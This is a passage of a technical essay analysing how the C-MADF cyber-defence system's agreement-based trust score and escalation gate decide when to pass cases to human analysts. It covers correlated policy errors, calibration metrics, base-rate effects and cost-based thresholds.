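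The two networks in each of these pairs started with identical weights except in the last layer and were trained on the same images, so they had more in common than networks from two separate training runs would. Networks that started from entirely random weights disagreed on 44% of the cartoons, with an error rate of 73%. The greater independence in training exposed more of the errors, but still far from all of them. For some changes of style, however, the disagreement rate stayed close to the error rate. Networks trained on cartoons and tested on artworks had an error rate of 25.6% and a disagreement rate of 25.3%.

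### The need for labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022) replied in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular. The equality holds if the networks are calibrated on the data in question, but checking this requires labels for those data, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted the point and added it as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

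Kirsch and Gal also gave a simpler account of the theorem. If p_k is the share of the pool that votes for class k, two independent networks disagree with probability

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

This number depends only on the votes, so it is the pool's predicted error rate. Calibration means, roughly, that the actual error rate matches the predicted one. In one of their examples, the correct answer is A in 70% of cases, but the model gives A a probability of 0.2. Its predicted error rate is 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 32%. If the model picks answers at random with those probabilities, its actual error rate is 62%.

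The formula also works for a single network that outputs probabilities, so a second network isn't essential. It measures total uncertainty, including aleatoric uncertainty, so even networks trained in the same way can disagree just because the evidence is ambiguous.

Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be taken for granted. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10, then evaluated them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but adds images from another source. As they gradually included images on which the networks disagreed more, all three of their calibration measures got worse, even on CIFAR-10, and calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10. Calibration was therefore worst on the kind of input for which an operator would most want it to be good.

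In their results, the test error rose almost linearly as images with more disagreement were added. This is encouraging for escalation because disagreement could help to rank these images by risk, even though it didn't give a trustworthy error rate.

### How shared mistakes weaken the check

The effect of shared mistakes is easiest to calculate for a choice between two actions. Suppose each policy has an error rate ε, and both are wrong together with probability b. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so they agree with probability 1 − 2ε + 2b. The error rate among agreed decisions is

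$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{b}{1 - 2\varepsilon + 2b}, \qquad b = \varepsilon^2 + \rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the policies' errors. It is 0 if knowing that one policy erred doesn't help predict whether the other did, and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. The table shows results for two policies that are each 90% accurate.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Disagree | Wrong when they agree |
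|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.44 | 5% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

When the two policies' errors are independent, agreement cuts the error rate from 10% to 1.2%. At a correlation of 0.5, the rate falls only to 6.0%, and at a correlation of 1 the second policy is useless as a check. Escalations fall as the correlation rises, from 18% of cases to 9% and then to none, so an operator who watched only the workload would think the system was improving.

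In the row for 0.44, the disagreement rate equals the error rate. With two possible actions, this happens only if each policy shares half of its errors with the other. So even when the theorem of Jiang and colleagues holds exactly, the error rate among agreed decisions is over four times what it would be if the policies erred independently.

Separately trained policies can still make correlated errors, because some cases are harder than others for any network. Suppose two policies classify 1,000 alerts. Both are right on the 800 clear ones, but the other 200 are so ambiguous that each policy guesses at random between two answers and gets about 100 wrong. By chance, the policies agree on about 100 of the ambiguous alerts and are wrong on about 50 of those. Including the clear alerts, they agree on about 900 and are wrong on about 50 of them, or 5.6%. Although the guesses are independent, the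 mistakes are correlated over the whole set because they all fall on the same 200 alerts.

A much larger experiment shows how uneven the difficulty can be. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, with an average accuracy of 94.4%. One test image was classified correctly in only 36% of the runs. Two of these networks, chosen at random, would both get that image wrong about 41% of the time. If every image were equally hard, the figure would be 0.3%. Jordan also found that a network's errors on different images were approximately independent, so failing on one image barely changed its chance of failing on another. This doesn't make two networks' errors on the same image independent over the test set.

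A larger set of actions makes agreement more informative, provided that mistakes are spread across the wrong actions. C-MADF has 18 actions. If two policies were each 90% accurate, and their errors were independent and spread evenly over the 17 wrong actions, fewer than 0.1% of their agreed choices would be wrong. But mistakes probably cluster on a few plausible actions. The roadmap can also reduce the choice to two actions, in which case the figures in the table apply again.

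### Different goals

The theorem doesn't cover the Blue and Red policies because it requires both decision-makers to be independent draws from the same training procedure, and therefore interchangeable. Blue and Red have different rewards, so swapping them would change the system. The theorem also assumes that each case has a single correct answer. If one policy chooses an outage to reduce the risk of compromise and the other doesn't, someone in the SOC has to decide whose priorities apply before anyone can call either choice a mistake.

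A simple model shows how two well-informed policies can disagree. Let p be the probability that a workstation is compromised, m the cost of leaving a compromised machine connected, and c the cost of isolating a healthy one. Isolation has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

Suppose the Blue policy treats a missed intrusion as ten times as bad as a needless isolation. It isolates the machine when the probability of an intrusion is above 9%. If the Red policy treats a needless isolation as four times as bad as a missed intrusion, it isolates only above 80%. Both may correctly estimate from many past cases that exactly half of the logins of a certain kind are malicious, and they will still disagree about every one of them. An analyst might resolve the case by phoning the administrator, who may have evidence that the logs don't contain.

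This model also gives the best argument for pairing policies with different goals. If both use the correct p, they agree to isolate the machine only when p is above 80% and to leave it alone only when p is at most 9%. The cases in between go to a person. But a single accurate estimate of p with two thresholds would sort the cases the same way, and the argument fails if both policies use the wrong p. Suppose a misleading pattern in the logs makes both behave as if p were 95% when it is 30%. They will agree to isolate, and 70% of the machines they cut off will be healthy.

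Shared gaps in experience can produce that kind of agreement without an attacker. If neither policy has encountered a new type of industrial controller, both may treat its unusual traffic like that of a familiar printer and leave it alone. Blue and Red are especially prone to this because they share a network design, a roadmap and a summary of each case. If the summary leaves out a relevant detail, neither policy can use that detail. An attacker who tampers with the telemetry behind the summary can also mislead both at once.

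Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes sufficiently diverse policies, and that with "correlated blind spots" the system may fail to bring up alternative explanations. They suggest training the policies to be more diverse and using a different kind of model for each.

Zhang and colleagues interpret disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, but their current design doesn't fit that interpretation well. They intend the rewards to be the only source of differences between the policies, in which case every disagreement would be about goals. Separate weights and random exploration probably also cause some differences, but the paper doesn't measure how much each source contributes.

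Training several copies of each policy from different random starting points would help show why the policies disagree. If all the Blue copies choose to isolate a machine and all the Red copies choose to wait, the disagreement is probably about costs. If the Blue copies disagree among themselves, their rewards can't be the reason, and the case is ambiguous or unfamiliar. The cartoon results show that copies can also be wrong together, which limits this test. It would still give an analyst more useful information than a single divergence score.

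In ablation tests, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, and the results hint at how far the policies' errors overlap. The system raised false alarms on 21.2% of harmless cases without the Red policy, 25.1% without the Blue policy, and 1.8% with both. If the full system raises an alarm only when both policies would, independent mistakes would give a false-alarm rate of about 5.3%. The observed rate is lower, so the policies seem to complement each other well on harmless traffic.

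The same calculation gives a less encouraging result for attacks. The system missed 3.7% of them without the Red policy, 2.8% without the Blue policy and 3.9% with both. If the full system misses an attack whenever either policy fails to raise an alarm, then both policies miss the same 3.7 + 2.8 − 3.9 = 2.6% of attacks, which is almost every attack that the Red policy misses. Agreement that a case is harmless may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement that it is an attack.

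These estimates are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they turn the two policies' choices into a verdict of "attack" or "harmless", and a policy may behave differently when trained alone. The gaps between the miss rates are also small enough to be due to chance, since the paper averages just three training runs and reports only that their standard deviation is below 0.02. A SOC could check this directly by recording what each policy would do on labelled cases and counting how often both make the same mistake, separately for attacks and harmless activity.

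### Other signals for asking for help

An agent could use policy disagreement, among other signals, to decide when to involve a person. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) studies this decision as a problem in its own right. The agent trains without access to an expert, then meets new conditions in which it can hand over control at a penalty. This resembles a defence agent that learns in a simulator and first works with an analyst after deployment. The paper's benchmark, YRC-Bench ("Yield and Request Control"), provides simulated experts and a range of environments for comparing methods of deciding when to ask.

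The main candidates for C-MADF fail in different ways.

| Signal | High when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low margin of one policy | Its two best actions are nearly tied | A policy can be confident and wrong |
| Disagreement among copies of one policy | Copies from different random starts choose differently | Copies can share a mistake |
| Disagreement between Blue and Red | Their goals or their estimates lead to different actions | It mixes conflicts over cost with ignorance |
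| Novelty | The case is unlike the training data | A familiar case can still be hard |
| Learned risk estimate | The agent predicts that it will fail | The estimate is unreliable on unfamiliar cases |

Comparing two networks doesn't always work better than using one network's own confidence. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) compared 19 image classifiers in pairs on images with added blur, fog and other corruptions. One test was to tell corrupted images from clean ones. For the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using a single network's highest probability gave an AUROC, the measure of ranking quality, of 0.829. Checking whether two networks chose the same class did worse, at 0.795. Comparing their full sets of probabilities, as C-MADF's divergence score can do, gave up to 0.835. The improvement over a single network was less than 0.01, although it was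 nearly 0.03 on CIFAR-100.

The choice of divergence measure also matters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the options in C-MADF, was among the best measures for detecting corrupted images but the worst for estimating error. Across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, error estimates based on the networks' top choices were off by a median of about 8%, compared with 20% for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (Each measure had its own matching definition of error, so the comparison isn't exact.) A high divergence can therefore be a good sign that the data have changed without indicating how many decisions are wrong. Schirmer and colleagues also found that the patterns behind these estimates broke down as calibration got worse, whichever measure they used.

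In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) entered several agents in a public competition to defend a simulated company network. Their best entry combined 37 policies with the same goal by majority vote and took second place. Its total score was −57.1, where 0 is a perfect defence, against −69.9 for their best entry without voting. But all their methods did worse on networks they hadn't trained on and against an attacker with an unfamiliar strategy, even though that strategy was less efficient. Wolk and colleagues also used the votes only to choose actions and didn't test whether a split vote predicted a mistake, as it would have to for an escalation rule based on agreement to work.

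The most informative comparison for C-MADF would replace the Red policy with a second copy of the Blue policy. A SOC could run both versions on the same labelled cases, set each to escalate the same number, and count the mistakes among the decisions left to the system. It should also test the Blue policy's margin alone, which requires no second network. If the original pair left fewer mistakes than either alternative, the Red policy's different goal would be helping to select cases for escalation. If it didn't, the Red policy might still reduce needless disruption, but its disagreement would be a poor reason to call an analyst.

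## Measuring calibration on labelled cases

A SOC needs a rule for what counts as a mistake before it can measure how often a system makes one, and most security datasets don't supply that rule. Their labels record only whether a case was an attack, but C-MADF chooses among 18 actions and can pick a bad one even after correctly recognising an attack. For example, isolating a server stops an intruder from copying its files but also locks out everyone who works on it, when blocking one network flow might have been enough.

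A SOC could count a decision as wrong if it disrupts a harmless machine, leaves an attack running, or does far more damage than the response an experienced analyst would have chosen. Evidence gathering is harder to judge, because it rarely does harm directly but gives an attacker more time. One solution is to judge each incident by the first action that disrupts something or closes the case. The analysts who label the cases shouldn't see the scores, since they might accept a doubtful decision if they knew it had scored 0.95.

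Labelling mistakes matter most at high scores. Suppose the system is right in 99% of the cases it scores 0.99, and analysts mislabel 2% of cases at random. The measured accuracy will be about 97%, so the system will wrongly appear overconfident.

The labelled cases must also be new to the system. One flood of traffic can produce thousands of nearly identical records. If some of these are in the training data and others in the test data, the test partly measures what the system has memorised. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assigning whole scenarios to the training, validation or test data. A SOC should do the same, and should use separate cases for fitting the score, setting the threshold and running the final check. It should count scenarios as well as records, because 10,000 records from 20 attacks mostly test how the system handles those 20 attacks.

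### From scores to a curve

Suppose a SOC groups 1,000 held-out cases by score and compares each group's average score with its share of correct decisions. The last two columns give the coverage and selective risk if the system accepts that group and all higher-scoring groups.

| Score | Cases | Average score | Share right | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 200 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 20% | 12.0% |
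| 0.8 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% | 13.2% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 80% | 17.6% |
| Below 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 100% | 21.9% |

The three lower groups are almost perfectly calibrated, but the top one is overconfident. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.9 would expect about 4% of the system's decisions to be wrong, but 12% would be. The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.021 because 80% of the cases are in the well-calibrated groups, which go to a person anyway at that threshold.

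Another problem, visible in the risk-coverage columns, is that raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts coverage from 50% to 20% but barely changes selective risk. The change sends another 300 cases to analysts, and the system would have got 258 of them right. Cattelan and Silva found an image classifier whose error rate at low coverage even rose as the threshold became stricter.

Accuracy measured on a small group of cases can be misleading. With 200 cases, an observed accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of 8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. With 25 cases, the standard error would be over 6 points. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting an error rate based on fewer than 50 accepted cases. Choosing a threshold also calls for formal confidence bounds.

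### Flaws in expected calibration error

ECE compares averages, so it can miss errors that cancel out. In the group between 0.7 and 0.8, the average score matches the accuracy exactly. But those 300 decisions could consist of 150 recommendations to isolate a machine, 60% of them right, and 150 to leave it alone, 90% of them right. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the medical example of a disease predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but not for patients with a particular history. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), which studies clinical diagnosis, computes the error separately for each class. A SOC could do so for each type of action and each type of device.

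Errors can also cancel within a bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that a bin can combine predictions that are too high with others that are too low. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer cases, so each bin's accuracy is less certain.

Tiny changes in the scores can also have a large effect on the ECE. In a SOC version of Gopalan and Hu's example, two kinds of alert are equally common, and the system is always right about one and always wrong about the other. If every case scores 0.5, the ECE is zero. If the right decisions score 0.501 and the wrong ones 0.499, the ECE is 0.499. Sorting the scores into bins doesn't help much. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both scores fall in the middle bin and the measured error is about zero, but with an even number, a boundary separates them and the error is about 0.5.

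Gopalan and Hu discuss an alternative called smooth calibration error, which changes only slightly when the scores change slightly. It is close to zero for both versions of the example, which is sensible if the scores are read as probabilities. But a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would accept every case in one version and only the right decisions in the other, so smooth calibration error can't replace the risk-coverage curve.

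The choice of bins matters most when scores bunch together. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the calibration of the language model GPT-5.2's confidence ratings for its own answers. Most ratings were at a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100, and going from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. The ETS may bunch too, since the largest possible disagreement moved it by only 0.07 in the earlier worked example. A SOC could use bins with equal numbers of cases and report the result for several bin counts.

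ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, because it counts random gaps in either direction as errors. If a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated and each bin has 20 cases, the average gap will be about 0.05 by chance. With 500 cases per bin, it will be about 0.01. Corrections for this bias exist, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can reliably estimate a squared version of ECE from a finite sample without further assumptions.

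Some studies instead report the Brier score, the average squared difference between each decision's score and its outcome, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. It needs no bins, but it depends on both calibration and the ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a better Brier score therefore doesn't by itself show better calibration.

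### Flaws in the area under the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gives very heavy weight to a few errors at the top of the ranking. With 1,000 cases, a wrong decision with the highest score adds 0.0075 to the AURC, while one in 100th place adds 0.0023, even though almost any threshold a SOC would choose accepts both decisions.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can reverse a comparison. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC. A handful of high-scoring errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images caused the reversal. A SOC that finds high-scoring errors should check their labels before concluding that the score is at fault.

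Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, instead of by the number accepted, before averaging over thresholds. They call the result the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). For right-or-wrong decisions it depends only on the accuracy and on the AUROC, the measure of ranking quality:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

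The ten cases in the first section had an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 15/16, which gives an AUGRC of 0.03. This means that, averaged over all thresholds, the system would act wrongly without a human check in 3% of all cases. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets.

The AUGRC is better for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold. Once a SOC has a threshold, Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk, which shows the operator how often the system is wrong when it acts alone.

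### Calibration among accepted cases

Since the system acts only on accepted cases, calibration matters most there. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, call this selective calibration. Applied to whether a decision is right, it requires

$$P\bigl(f(X)=Y \mid \kappa(X)=s,\; g(X)=1\bigr) = s$$

for every score s among the accepted cases. In words, a share s of the accepted decisions scored s must be right. In the table of 1,000 cases, with a threshold of 0.9, accepted decisions have an average score of 0.96 and an accuracy of 88%. The escalated cases have an average score of 0.75, and the system would have been right in 76% of them. The score is therefore accurate only for cases in which nobody relies on it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes this comparison between accepted and rejected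 cases at every abstention rate.

If the gate uses only a threshold on the score, a fully calibrated score is also selectively calibrated. With C-MADF's divergence trigger added, this may no longer hold. Suppose 100 cases have an ETS of 0.85 and the system is right in 85 of them. The divergence trigger escalates 20 of the 100, including 11 in which the system was right. The system is right in 74 of the remaining 80, or 92.5%, so the score is now too low. If the system is instead right in more than 85% of the escalated cases, accuracy among the accepted cases falls below 85% and the score is too high. A SOC should therefore measure calibration after applying both triggers.

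Fisch and colleagues go further by designing a gate to improve calibration. In their example, the predictor is calibrated for one kind of input and off by a fixed amount for the other, so a gate that accepts only the first kind removes the error. In a SOC, the two kinds might be familiar office computers and a new type of industrial controller. To find such groups, they train a small network on the predictor's confidence and several measures of how unusual the input is, and require the gate to accept a minimum share of cases. Across tests with images and lung scans, this reduced calibration error, summarised over coverage levels, by 18–25% compared with standard rules such as accepting the most confident predictions.

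Fisch and colleagues found that simpler gates, which rejected inputs that certain standard outlier detectors marked as unusual, sometimes made calibration worse than no rejection at all. The ETS similarly gives credit to cases that resemble past experience. This may be sensible, but it could also make the accepted scores less trustworthy, and only labelled cases can show whether it does.

The lung-scan model predicted whether a patient would develop cancer within six years, and its test used 1,337 scans from a single hospital. A gate that kept the most confident 90% of predictions rejected a disproportionate number of the patients who did develop cancer, because the confident predictions were mostly of low risk. A cyber-defence gate could likewise escalate most attacks and have a low selective risk because the cases it kept were mostly easy and harmless. Analysts would still see those attacks,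 but the response would be slower. Reporting coverage and selective risk separately for attacks and harmless cases would show this. Pugnana and colleagues include a similar check in their benchmark.

### What the ETS was fitted to predict

Zhang and colleagues use the word "calibration" for the step in which they choose the three main weights of the ETS. They give every labelled scenario j a reliability target R_j between 0 and 1, and find the weights that minimise the squared error:

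$$\min_{w}\sum_j\bigl(\text{ETS}(s_j;w)-R_j\bigr)^2 \quad\text{with } w_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i=1$$

If R_j were 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, this would minimise the Brier score. But as well as correctness, the target also depends on whether the case is consistent with the causal graph and whether the policies' outputs stay stable when the inputs change slightly. The paper doesn't report the weight of each criterion.

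With correctness, causal consistency and stability weighted equally, a wrong action that is fully consistent with the causal graph and perfectly stable has a target of 0.67, even though it gets 0 for correctness. A right action with a causal consistency of 0.2 and a stability of 0.3 has a target of 0.50. An ETS that matched these targets perfectly would rank the wrong action above the right one, so a score fitted to this mixture doesn't estimate how often the system is right. Stability and causal consistency are still worth valuing, since an action that was right by luck may not be right next time.

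Fitting the weights is too restrictive to produce calibrated scores, even with a better target, because a weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest components. If Clarity, Completeness and Confidence are all near 0.9 in cases where the system is right 70% of the time, no choice of weights can bring the score down to 0.7. The final rescaling could, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they chose its settings.

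*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* treats learning a score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as separate operations. The ETS lacks the calibration step. A common method is logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts each score into a probability of being right. As long as the curve rises with the score, this wouldn't change the ranking, so it couldn't improve a poor one.

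### A test with part of the answer built in

Zhang and colleagues planned to evaluate the fitted score on held-out data by measuring its prediction error and checking whether the score rises with the sufficiency of the evidence and the agreement between the policies. They do not give the prediction error, but they report that high scores occur mostly in cases with strong causal support and low divergence, which they call "monotonic alignment".

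Part of that alignment is guaranteed, because divergence is an input to the ETS. All else equal, closer agreement produces a higher score, even if the policies agree on the wrong action every time. The alignment with causal support is more informative, because the confidence scores from the causal graph don't enter the ETS directly. But it shows only how the score relates to the evidence, not whether the system acted correctly.

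Monotonic alignment is also a claim about ranking, so halving every score would preserve it but ruin the calibration. To support "calibrated escalation", the paper would need to compare scores with observed accuracy, but it gives no reliability diagram or calibration error. It also doesn't report the system's coverage or how often it escalated, so a reader can't place it on a risk-coverage curve. The test cases already have attack labels, so the paper could have included at least a rough version of each of these without new data.

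Zhang and colleagues are more cautious in the body of the paper than in the abstract. They call the alignment "preliminary evidence" that the score suits triage and escalation, and say it doesn't definitively confirm real-world trustworthiness. They also want future tests to measure how long analysts take to decide and how often they override the system.

### The published detection results

The paper's numerical results are about detection. Zhang and colleagues used CICIoT2023, a public dataset of laboratory traffic from internet-connected devices. It includes normal activity and attacks such as floods, network scans and attacks on web applications. They reduced the labels to "attack" or "benign" and compared C-MADF with three published detectors, which they tuned on the same data. The last three rows of the table give the ablation tests in full, and all figures are averages over three training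 runs.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MADF | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.979 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 0.985 | 0.941 | 0.962 | 8.4% |
| BiLSTM IDS | 0.982 | 0.915 | 0.947 | 9.7% |
| DUGAT-LSTM | 0.979 | 0.905 | 0.941 | 11.2% |
| C-MADF without the Red policy | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without the Blue policy | 0.957 | 0.972 | 0.964 | 25.1% |
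| C-MADF without the causal graph | 0.903 | 0.959 | 0.930 | 59.4% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. F1 is their harmonic mean. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.

C-MADF has higher recall and fewer false positives than all three published detectors. A stricter threshold alone can't explain this, because it would normally reduce recall as well as false positives. The reported limit of 0.02 on the standard deviation between runs is loose for a false-positive rate of 0.018, but the gap to the best published detector is much larger than that limit, at 6.6 percentage points. Removing the causal graph worsened results the most, which suggests that much of the improvement in false positives depends on the graph and not only on the two policies.

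Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they counted escalated cases, which is a bigger uncertainty. If they left out the cases that C-MADF would have passed to a person, the comparison favours C-MADF, because the other detectors had to decide every case.

### When attacks are rare

The results also reveal how common attacks were in the test data. If π is the share of cases that are attacks, then

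$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

For C-MADF, the left side is 0.997 ÷ 0.003, or about 332, and recall divided by the false-positive rate is about 53. Attacks must therefore have outnumbered harmless cases by about 6.2 to 1, making up about 86% of the test cases. The other six rows all give about 85%, and rounding can account for the difference.

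Because most of the cases are attacks, a program could score well by calling every case an attack. It would have a precision of about 0.85, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.92. C-MADF without its causal graph does barely better, with an F1 of 0.930.

In a working network, harmless cases vastly outnumber attacks. In the next table, C-MADF's recall and false-positive rate stay fixed and only the share of attacks changes.

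| Share of cases that are attacks | "Attack" verdicts that are right | "Harmless" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 99.7% | 20% |
| 10% | 86% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 35% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.004% |

In 100,000 cases with one attack per 1,000, C-MADF would catch about 96 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,800 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1.8% to below 0.1%. Just over 1% of the alarms from the best of the other detectors would be real, so C-MADF's advantage remains large.

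An attack rate of one in 1,000 may be too low, because C-MADF investigates cases that another tool has already flagged. If one flagged case in ten were an attack, 86% of its alarms would be real. A SOC needs to know what share of its own cases are attacks, counting only the kind of cases the system handles.

The table also shows that "harmless" verdicts become more reliable as attacks become rarer. About a fifth of these verdicts were missed attacks in the test data, but almost none would be if only one case in 1,000 were an attack.

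### Correcting the score for a different base rate

The share of attacks, or base rate, affects calibration in the same way. Suppose a SOC has used the test data to convert the system's output into a calibrated probability p that a case is an attack. If the base rate changes from π to π′, the new probability p′ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

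At the test base rate of 86%, a probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Lowering the base rate to one in 1,000 divides those odds by about 6,100, so the corrected probability is 1.6%. The evidence in the case is just as strong, but most of the original 99% came from how common attacks were in the test data.

The ETS needs more care because it scores the recommended action, not the probability of an attack. Suppose it had been calibrated on the test data separately for each action, and that isolating a machine is right exactly when there is an attack. At the new base rate, a recommendation to isolate a machine, scored at 0.99, would be right only 1.6% of the time. A recommendation to leave a machine alone, scored at 0.80, would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Correcting for the base rate reverses the order of the two cases, so no single curve that rises with the ETS can correct both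 scores. A SOC would have to calibrate and correct each type of action separately.

The correction may also have to change the action. Under the earlier cost model, the Blue policy should isolate a machine only if the probability of an intrusion is above 9%, so at 1.6% it should leave the machine connected. Policies trained on data with as high a proportion of attacks as the test data may keep recommending isolation, and correcting the score afterwards will only send those recommendations to an analyst. Retraining the policies with a realistic base rate would address the cause.

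The formula assumes that attacks and harmless cases look the same as before and that only their proportions have changed. A new network has its own kinds of harmless traffic, and an attacker can alter how attacks appear, so the SOC should check the corrected scores against live cases. Labelling a few hundred alarms would show whether precision is closer to 5% or 99.7%. Missed attacks are much harder to count. In the example of 100,000 cases, about four are hidden among more than 98,000 "harmless" verdicts, and an analyst who checked 1% of those verdicts would probably find none. The SOC would have to stage its own attacks to measure how many the system misses.

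## Choosing the escalation threshold

Once a SOC has a set of labelled cases, it can choose the score below which a case goes to a person. It can base this threshold on the costs of mistakes and reviews, the highest error rate it will accept, or the number of cases its analysts can handle.

| Starting point | What the SOC needs | What stays uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Calibrated probabilities and a cost for each kind of mistake | Error rate and workload |
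| Error rate | Labelled cases, and a good ranking if the system is to handle many cases | Workload |
| Workload | Recent scores, without labels | Error rate |

### Weighing mistakes against reviews

Chow's 1970 rule compares two expected costs. Let q be the probability that the recommended action is wrong, L the cost of a wrong action and r the cost of a review. Acting alone costs qL on average. If the analyst always gets the case right, escalating costs r, so escalation is cheaper when

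$$q > \frac{r}{L}$$

If a review costs 1 and a wrong action costs 50, the system should escalate whenever the chance of error exceeds 2%. Analysts make mistakes too. If they get a share h of escalated cases wrong, escalating costs r + hL, and the condition becomes

$$q > \frac{r}{L} + h$$

If analysts get 1% of cases wrong, the limit on the system's chance of error rises to 3%. The analysts' error rate should be measured on escalated cases, which are harder than average. If analysts got 10% of those wrong, the system should keep any case where its own chance of error is at most 12%.

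The cost of a review can also vary from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. If a review costs 3 at night because someone has to wake an analyst, the night-time limit for a perfect analyst is 6%.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. An operator who reads the ETS as a probability would set the threshold at 0.98, but this is correct only if cases scoring 0.98 are wrong 2% of the time. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody knows these probabilities exactly in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With a 2% limit, for example, a case is treated the same way whether its chance of error is 0.1% or 1%. A SOC should therefore concentrate its labelling on cases near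 the threshold. It would need more than 100 of them, because 100 would contain only two errors on average, too few to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4%.

The costs are often harder to estimate than the probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of assigning a cost to disengaging a car's autopilot, and prefer to set a target error rate instead.

### Isolating a machine or leaving it alone

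Using a single value of L treats all wrong actions as equally bad. Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris (2008), in *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification*, assume that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack. That is reasonable when an alarm only interrupts an analyst, but an autonomous agent may respond to a false alarm by cutting off a machine. Zhang and colleagues warn that in power grids and water plants, false positives can disrupt operations as much as the attacks themselves.

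Suppose a review costs 1, needlessly isolating an office computer costs 20, and missing an intrusion costs 200. The last two costs have the same ten-to-one ratio as for the Blue policy in the earlier cost model. If p is the probability of an intrusion, isolating the computer costs 20(1 − p) on average and leaving it alone costs 200p. If the analyst is always right, the system should isolate the computer without a review only when p is above 95%, leave it alone without one only when p is below 0.5%, and escalate to the analyst in between.

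A recommendation to isolate therefore has to be right at least 95% of the time, and a recommendation to leave the computer alone at least 99.5% of the time, so the two need separate thresholds. If both used 0.95, even a perfectly calibrated score would let the system ignore computers with up to a 5% chance of an intruder, at an expected cost of as much as ten reviews each. If both used 0.995, analysts would have to review many isolations that the system could have carried out alone at lower expected cost. A controller that runs water pumps needs a higher isolation threshold. If isolating it needlessly costs as much as 500 reviews, the system should isolate it without review only when p is above 99.8%.

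Analyst mistakes shift the two thresholds unevenly. If analysts get 1% of cases wrong, whether or not there is an intruder, the threshold for isolating the office computer drops from 95% to 86%, because an analyst who wrongly clears a compromised machine causes a loss of 200. The threshold for leaving it alone rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%.

Doing nothing is an action that needs a gate, and usually a stricter one than isolation does. Zhang and colleagues prove that a gate on disruptive actions can't increase needless disruption, because it only blocks disruptive actions. For the same reason, it can't catch a decision to ignore an intruder. Their pseudocode goes further than the proof requires by checking both triggers at every step, including the step that closes a case, but it uses the same thresholds for every action.

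### Guaranteeing an error rate

A SOC that can't price its mistakes can put a ceiling on them, for example that at most 1% of the system's own decisions may be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), looks for the lowest threshold that satisfies such a ceiling, using m labelled cases:

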